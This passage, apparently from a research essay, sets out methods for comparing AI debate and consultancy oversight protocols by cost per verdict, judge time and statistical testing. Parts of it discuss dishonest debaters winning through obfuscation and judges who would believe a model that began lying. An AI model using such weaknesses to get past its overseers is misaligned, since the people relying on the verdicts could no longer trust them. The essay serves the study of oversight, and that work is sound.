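Penalties let judges spend more time on hard questions and less on easy ones, which is closer to how an overseer would work. They rely on judges knowing when more reading would help, and the early-stopping errors suggest that people often don't. If minutes are the scarce resource, the penalty should apply to minutes instead of rounds.

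Researchers could also let judges take as long as they like and record the time. The human debates in the 2023 experiment could stretch over days, and one judge apologized for overlooking an argument with "not sure where I was mentally last week". Researchers should therefore count only the time when the judge has the transcript open, and record time spent waiting for a model's reply separately. They should also hide the speakers' timing from the judge. Michael and colleagues showed the judge both debaters' speeches together because the dishonest debater often took longer to write.

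Recorded time is useful for comparing protocols but misleading for comparing individual verdicts. As with length, hard questions can make extra time look harmful. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. They similarly found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, perhaps because those who already knew the answer hardly needed to ask. Adjusting debate's lead in accuracy for the minutes each judge took would have the same problem. It's safer to assign protocols at random and report the average accuracy and average time of each.

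Measuring time would add little to the cost of an experiment. With about 240 verdicts per protocol, as in the main human experiment by Khan and colleagues, and a standard deviation of six minutes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two protocols would be about one minute either way. Repeated verdicts by the same judges on the same questions would change the interval somewhat, but a difference of several minutes would still be easy to detect.

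None of these controls shows whether the speakers are worth listening to. Testing that requires judges who work alone for the same amount of time. On QuALITY, this means giving people the story for nine minutes, enough to read about 2,200 words of it. If people who skim and search the story are right as often as people who judge a debate, the debate has saved no time. Recchia and colleagues included a group like this, who worked without any AI help, but it had only ten people, so it provides only a rough reference point.

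A model judge needs the same baseline, measured in tokens. If it reads a 1,200-token debate and reasons for 2,000 tokens, it should also try the problem alone with at least 3,200 tokens of reasoning, in one attempt or split across several votes, provided the task hides nothing from the judge. Reading a token usually takes less compute than generating one, so this baseline slightly favours the judge working alone and is a demanding test for debate. On a hidden-text task, the judge would instead need access to part of the story, because extra reasoning can't supply evidence the judge hasn't seen.

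## Comparing protocols by accuracy at a given cost

Matching protocols on words, drafts or minutes always leaves some other resource unequal. Researchers can instead give every protocol the same budget and spend it on whatever helps that protocol most. That might be a critic for debate, and longer reasoning or a better judge for consultancy. Repeating this at several budgets gives each protocol a cost-accuracy curve, which plots judge accuracy against cost per verdict.

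### Cost per verdict and the Pareto front

The cost of a verdict has three parts:

cost per verdict = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + judge minutes × price of a minute

The token counts cover every model, including a judge model, and they include hidden reasoning and discarded drafts. If a person judges, the last term is mostly wages. Judge minutes are different from the time a protocol takes to run. Elasky and colleagues list 20 minutes per problem for three of their four gpt-oss protocols, but most of that time was spent waiting in the provider's queue.

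Testing at one budget can mislead because extra spending improves accuracy more for some protocols than for others. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports the cost of several ways of using a judge model to assess other models' work. Scoring items one at a time cost $2 to $7 for each half-year of data, and comparing items in pairs cost $55 to $105. Extra spending generally improved accuracy only for the pairwise method, so its advantage depended on the budget.

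A setting is on the Pareto front if no other setting is both at least as cheap and at least as accurate, with an advantage on one of the two. An overseer can ignore everything off the front. To choose between two settings on it, with costs C₁ and C₂ and accuracies A₁ and A₂, the useful figure is

extra cost per additional correct verdict = (C₂ − C₁) / (A₂ − A₁)

If this comes to $60, the more expensive setting is worth using when a wrong verdict does more than $60 of damage.

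### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Input tokens cost $5 per million and output tokens $25 per million. Debate uses more tokens than consultancy, but its judges reach a given accuracy in fewer minutes. The last three columns give the cost per verdict at three hourly wages for the judge.

| Protocol and accuracy | Input tokens | Output tokens | Judge minutes | $6 an hour | $18 an hour | $60 an hour |
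|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 75% | 60,000 | 12,000 | 3 | $0.90 | $1.50 | $3.60 |
| Consultancy, 75% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 4 | $0.60 | $1.40 | $4.20 |
| Debate, 80% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 4 | $1.40 | $2.20 | $5.00 |
| Consultancy, 80% | 40,000 | 8,000 | 6 | $1.00 | $2.20 | $6.40 |
| Debate, 85% | 200,000 | 40,000 | 6 | $2.60 | $3.80 | $8.00 |
| Consultancy, 85% | 80,000 | 16,000 | 12 | $2.00 | $4.40 | $12.80 |

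At $60 an hour, debate is cheaper at every level of accuracy. With a budget of $5 per verdict, debate reaches 80% accuracy and consultancy reaches 75%. At $6 an hour, consultancy is cheaper at every level of accuracy, and a budget of $2 per verdict gets 85% accuracy with consultancy and 80% with debate.

The two protocols cost the same when

price of a judge minute = (debate's model cost − consultancy's model cost) / (consultancy's minutes − debate's minutes)

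For 85% accuracy, the two protocols cost the same when the overseer's wage is ($2.00 − $0.80) / (12 − 6) = $0.20 a minute, or $12 an hour. The break-even wage is $18 an hour for 80% accuracy and $24 for 75%. Between $12 and $24 an hour, the curves cross, so which protocol is better depends on how accurate the verdicts must be. At $18, for example, consultancy is cheaper for 75% accuracy, the protocols tie at 80%, and debate is cheaper for 85%.

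The crossing points also depend on token prices. If these prices tripled, the break-even wages would triple to $36, $54 and $72, and consultancy would be cheaper at every level for a judge paid $18.

The human debates run by Michael and colleagues suggest that debate can save judging time, as the example assumes, but their debates with GPT-4 don't.

### Points from a real experiment

For model judges, Elasky and colleagues report enough data to plot accuracy against cost. The table combines their cost estimates with the judges' error rates. "Solution only" means the judge saw the proposed solution without any arguments, and "one critique" means it also saw the critic's opening assessment. The first column gives the accuracy of approving every solution, which requires no judge.

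| Debater and judge | Approve everything | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 78.3%, $0.016 | 80.5%, $0.035 | 88.7%, $0.021 | 87.9%, $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 75.8%, $0.06 | 80.8%, $0.22 | 90.8%, $0.13 | 91.7%, $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 63.0%, $0.43 | 69.7%, $1.48 | 80.0%, $0.76 | 80.7%, $1.55 |
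| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 83.3%, $0.001 | 81.9%, $0.002 | 82.0%, $0.002 | 83.1%, $0.003 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 74.9%, $0.009 | 76.4%, $0.022 | 77.4%, $0.012 | 77.6%, $0.033 |

Consultancy isn't on the cost-accuracy front in any row. For the larger Qwen pairing, adding one critique to the solution costs half a cent and raises accuracy by 10.4 points, so each additional correct verdict costs about 5 cents. With the gpt-oss models, the judge was most accurate when it read only the solution, which was also the cheapest option, although the differences are small.

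Full debate is on the front in three rows, by less than a point each time. With Gemini, it got one more problem right out of 120 than the single critique did and cost $0.36 more per problem, or about $43 for the additional correct verdict. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, and a front drawn through measured points will include some settings that are there by luck.

An overseer can also use different settings for different problems. With the Opus models, having the judge read only the solution cost $0.43 and scored 63.0%. For the same amount, the overseer could get a critique for a random 57% of problems, approve the rest unread, and score about 71.5%. A point below the straight line between two others is therefore a poor choice, even if it is technically on the front. Choosing which problems get the critique should work better than picking them at random. Wunderlich and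 colleagues found that a large amount of extra computation added 9 points on questions their model usually got wrong and 2.2 points on those it usually got right, and they suggest using more computation on the hard ones.

These figures count all errors equally, which may not suit the purpose of the comparison. In training, approving a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. With the Opus models, the critique raised accuracy by 17 points, entirely because wrong rejections fell from 21.0% of all verdicts to 0.8%. Wrong approvals rose from 16.0% to 19.2%, so the critique would look like a waste of money if judged by cost per wrong approval avoided.

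A deeper problem with putting accuracy on the vertical axis is that a protocol can score well without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe one such protocol, OpenTrust, in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust takes almost no effort to judge and, with today's mostly truthful models, would beat many real protocols on accuracy, but the judge would also believe a model that started lying. Researchers should include OpenTrust as a baseline, as the first column of the table does. They should also plot the agent score difference, which measures how much better a speaker scores by defending the truth and is zero for OpenTrust.

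### How the comparison can go wrong

Tuning a protocol's settings on the test questions tends to inflate its score. Suppose ten settings of a protocol are all 80% accurate. If researchers test each on 200 questions with independent errors, the best will score about 84% on average. Choosing the settings on separate questions removes this boost.

**Tuning one protocol harder.** An overseer can spend part of its budget on a more capable judge, which helps some protocols more than others. When Elasky and colleagues replaced their Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in macro-F1, while debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. When they also simplified the judge prompt, debate's lead shrank to 1.9 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.12). A study that tuned only debate would have missed this. Consultancy's best score, 0.820, was still below the 0.846 that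 a single critique reached with the small judge. The large judge was also the same model as the debaters, so this was hardly weak oversight any more.

**Counting tokens across models.** Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same argument may be 130 tokens for one model and 150 for another. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. Researchers can therefore safely compare token totals when protocols use the same models in the same proportions, but should otherwise convert them to money or computation. Token estimates based on text length can also be inaccurate. When Elasky and colleagues reran five Qwen debates, the provider reported fewer tokens than they had estimated from the number of characters, though the cost was similar.

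Leaving out hidden reasoning understates a protocol's cost, because providers usually bill it as output, the more expensive kind of token. Elasky and colleagues' Claude figures include hidden reasoning where the provider reported it. Their gpt-oss figures include only the reasoning that the provider returned, so the real amounts may be higher. If debaters reason before every argument, an omission like this makes debate look cheaper than it is.

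Many providers charge less for cached input, meaning input that repeats the start of an earlier prompt. Debaters reread the same source text and transcript, so this discount matters more to debate than to consultancy. A fair cost formula gives cached tokens a separate term with their own price, because counting them at full price overstates debate's cost and omitting them understates it.

Experimenters may also reuse stored answers. Elasky and colleagues' costs exclude writing the proposer's solutions, which already existed. Including that expense would raise every protocol's cost by the same amount, so the extra cost per correct verdict would not change. Debate would look relatively less expensive, though, because the ratio of $0.99 to $0.72 is smaller than the ratio of $0.49 to $0.22.

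Dropping questions that fail in one protocol can make that protocol look more accurate than it is. Long debates can exceed a model's limits or end in a verdict that a program can't read, and the questions that cause this are probably harder than average. Suppose debate gives a readable verdict on 900 of 1,000 questions and is right on 90% of those, while consultancy gives one on all 1,000 and is right on 83%. Debate leads by seven points if its missing verdicts are ignored, but if they count as wrong, it scores 81% and trails by two.

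Failures on this scale do occur. Under the simpler prompt, a program could read only 87% of gpt-oss debate verdicts, down from over 99%. For their main comparisons, Elasky and colleagues kept only questions that every protocol had completed, which excluded less than 5% of any dataset. This treats the protocols equally, but the results cover only those questions. In the table above, the consultancy figure for the smallest judge comes from more problems than the neighbouring figures (1,138 against about 988), so it isn't strictly comparable with them.

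Retries of failed calls belong in the cost. A call that succeeds 87% of the time needs 1 / 0.87 = 1.15 attempts on average. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) adjusts its prices this way. Changing the settings to avoid failures can distort the comparison. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, three debate set-ups had prompts so long that they could run only with half the usual token budget. The study reports them separately so that readers don't mistake the effect of a smaller budget for an effect of the debate.

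### Testing the difference

Protocols should answer the same questions, and the test should use that fact. The paired bootstrap does so without assuming much about the data:

1. For each question, record whether each protocol gave the right verdict and what it cost.
2. Draw as many questions as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Each drawn question brings the results of all protocols with it.
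3. Calculate the difference in accuracy, and in average cost, on the drawn questions.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

Elasky and colleagues repeated the resampling 10,000 times. If several people judged each question, the resampling should keep their verdicts together, and if several questions come from one story, it should draw whole stories.

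Pairing matters because hard questions tend to be hard under every protocol. Suppose that debate is right on 84% of 400 questions and consultancy on 80%. Their separate 95% intervals are about 80.4% to 87.6% and 76.1% to 83.9%, which overlap. But suppose also that only debate was right on 8% of questions and only consultancy on 4%. For paired results,

standard error = √[(0.08 + 0.04 − 0.04²) / 400] = 1.7 points

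so the interval for debate's lead is 0.6 to 7.4 points, and the lead is significant. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* marks every system whose separate interval overlaps the best one's as equally good. This rule can miss real differences when the systems answer the same questions.

The same procedure works for whole curves. Each draw produces a new pair of curves, so researchers can report how often debate is more accurate at each budget and how much the crossing point varies. A crossing at $18 an hour means little if it ranges from $5 to $90 across draws.

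As with tests of extra rounds, a non-significant result doesn't show that two protocols are equivalent unless the whole interval for the difference fits within a margin fixed in advance. A significant difference can also fit within that margin. If the margin is 3 points, an interval from +0.5 to +2.5 shows a real difference that is too small to matter. Elasky and colleagues found no clear gain from debate on two pairings, with intervals from −0.9 to +3.7 points and from −3.4 to +3.1. Neither interval fits within 3 points, and Elasky and colleagues are right not to call the protocols equivalent.

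Costs give a principled way to set the margin. If debate costs $0.36 more per verdict and a wrong verdict does $20 of damage, debate has to raise accuracy by 0.36 / 20 = 1.8 percentage points to pay for itself. If the gain is smaller than that, debate is the worse choice even if the gain is statistically significant.

### Separate bounds for the debaters and the judge

Theoretical research on debate also measures the debaters' work separately from the judge's. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats a task as a procedure of T steps, some of which require human judgement. In the simplest version, model A writes out every step, model B flags one as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. The guarantee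 holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computation.

| | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always answer a question the same way | T × log T | ℓ × log T | a constant number |
| People's answers vary | K² × T × log T | K² + ℓ × log T | K² |

Here ℓ is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how much the final answer can shift when the probabilities of people's answers shift slightly. One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Model A leaves out a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. Model B objects, human raters look at that one study, and A wins if roughly three-quarters of them find a clear flaw.

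The table gives rates of growth and leaves out constant multipliers, which can be very large. In the protocol for varying answers, the judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 human judgements, where d is 150 × K rounded up. Even with K = 1, that is about 20 million judgements to settle one objection, and the honest side is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time. The proof shows that the need for human judgement doesn't grow with the length of the task, but its numbers are unsuitable for a cost formula.

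*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a later result with much smaller constants, but it measures something more abstract, the number of bits that a judge must inspect. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, then log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. For a circuit of about a million gates, one debater writes down the value of every gate and the other names a gate that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate, one for its claimed value and two for its inputs, which makes 23 bits from a transcript of over a million. Debate reduces the judge's reading by having the debaters write more, which favours it when judge time is expensive.

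In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study a theoretical counterpart to consultancy, removing the second debater and asking what a judge can still verify. No such method can work for every task, because in some tasks a single wrong judgement among thousands changes the result, and without an opponent to point it out, the judge would have to check them all. They therefore assume that the result stays the same if up to a share ε of the human judgements are wrong. In one of their protocols, the judge then needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε. If ε is 1%, that means some multiple of 100 checks, whereas a debate needs a constant number. Removing the opponent therefore takes less model computation but more human judgement, as in the invented example. However, these protocols rely on cryptographic techniques that a consultant writing ordinary prose doesn't use.

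### When honest argument costs more

Giving both debaters the same compute may be unfair, because refuting a false claim can take much more compute than making it. A programmer can write "this handles every edge case" in five words, but a critic may have to try hundreds of inputs to find the one that fails.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) discusses an extreme case. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains an actual factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. But to say which claim about a range is false, the honest debater has to find a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater wins using almost no compute, and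 doubling the compute available to both debaters wouldn't change that.

The remedy removes the need for the honest side to locate the error. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If one of ten ranges must contain a factor and nobody knows which, the estimator can give the subclaim about each range a 10% chance of being false, and the prover can't reliably gain by disputing those probabilities.

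The estimator still needs more computation than the prover. In the version of July 2026, which corrects an error in the main theorem, its size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims at each level, d the number of levels, n the length of the question and η the advantage that a dishonest prover may keep. Each unit of this size can include a call to the prover's own model. Going from two subclaims to four multiplies the estimator's computation by 128, and halving η multiplies it by four. The paper calls this effort comparable to the prover's, which is true in the sense that it doesn't explode with the difficulty of the subclaims. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure it uses to construct one needs the right answers, so it can't be run in practice.

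Experiments should fix the total budget of a debate and vary how the debaters share it. Researchers can't give more to the honest side, because an overseer wouldn't know which side that is. They can instead divide the budget by role, for example with a quarter for the model that proposes a solution and three-quarters for its critic, and test whether the judge does better than with an even split. The dishonest side could also be the one that uses more computation. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater often took longer to write. Reporting computation separately for the sides with right and wrong answers would show which uses more.

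### Changing prices and the cost of training

One objection to comparing costs is that prices change so quickly that the results will soon be out of date. Prices also vary between models at any one time. In the study of software tests that counted retries, 100,000 evaluations cost $101 with GPT-4o Mini and $7,896 with GPT-5 at high effort, with almost the same error.

Publishing quantities as well as prices solves most of this problem, since anyone can then recalculate the costs. Also, which of two protocols is cheaper at a given accuracy depends only on the ratio between the price of tokens and the price of judging time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a break-even point that likewise depends on prices only through the ratio of human to model prices. It applies to a related choice, between having people label a sample and combining fewer human labels with many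 decisions from a model judge. If tokens keep getting cheaper while wages don't, the comparison will increasingly favour whichever protocol uses less judge time.

But the quantities also go out of date. A newer model may reason for ten times as long before each argument, or judge so well alone that it needs no help. A cost-accuracy curve describes particular models, so updating the prices won't make it apply to their successors.

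A second objection is that oversight is often meant for training, which spreads its cost over many later uses. This applies to judge time as well as to discarded drafts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people judge 50,000 training debates for six minutes each at $60 an hour. The judging costs $300,000, but if the trained model is then used 100 million times, that adds only 0.3 cents to each use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a set-up for doubly-efficient debate in which people judge only during training. Afterwards the two models still debate each answer, and the user trusts the first model unless the second objects. The second model's tokens therefore still add to the cost of each use, while judge time adds very little.

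This is a good reason to keep training and running costs separate, but it also changes what a study has to measure. Better verdicts don't guarantee a better model after training, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A study should therefore compare models trained under each protocol with the same total budget and score them against known answers. Protocols may also differ in how much training they need, which the cost per verdict doesn't measure. If a debate picks one of four subclaims at random at each of ten levels, it finds a single hidden flaw about once in 4¹⁰, or a million, attempts. Prover-estimator debate needs a number of debates that grows as ρ¹⁰, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors in its subclaims. With ρ = 2, that is about a thousand debates.

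### What a study should report

Others can recompute a comparison if they have the results for each question, and averages alone aren't enough. Elasky and colleagues publish their prompts, run records and stored outputs, which covers much of what follows. A full report would include:

- **Models and dates:** the exact version of every speaker, preference model and judge, when the experiment ran, and the prices used.
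- **Tokens per verdict:** new input, cached input, visible output and hidden reasoning, listed separately for each model and each side of the debate, with a note of any that are estimates.
- **Protocol settings:** speakers, rounds, drafts per argument, limits on length and reasoning, and the number of words the judge actually read.
- **Judge time:** active minutes per verdict, with waiting time listed separately, and the judges' pay and time rules.
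- **Tuning:** every setting and prompt tried for each protocol, and which questions the researchers used to choose among them.
- **Results for each question:** the right answer, the answer each speaker defended, the verdict, the judge's stated probability and the cost, under every protocol.
- **Failures:** which questions failed under which protocol, how many retries they took, and how the analysis counted them.
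- **Baselines:** the accuracy and cost of the judge working alone, and of accepting whatever the stronger model says.
- **Uncertainty:** paired confidence intervals for the differences in accuracy and cost, and any equivalence margin, with the date on which the researchers fixed it.
- **Training:** the computation and human judgements spent on training the speakers or the judge, kept separate from the cost of each verdict.
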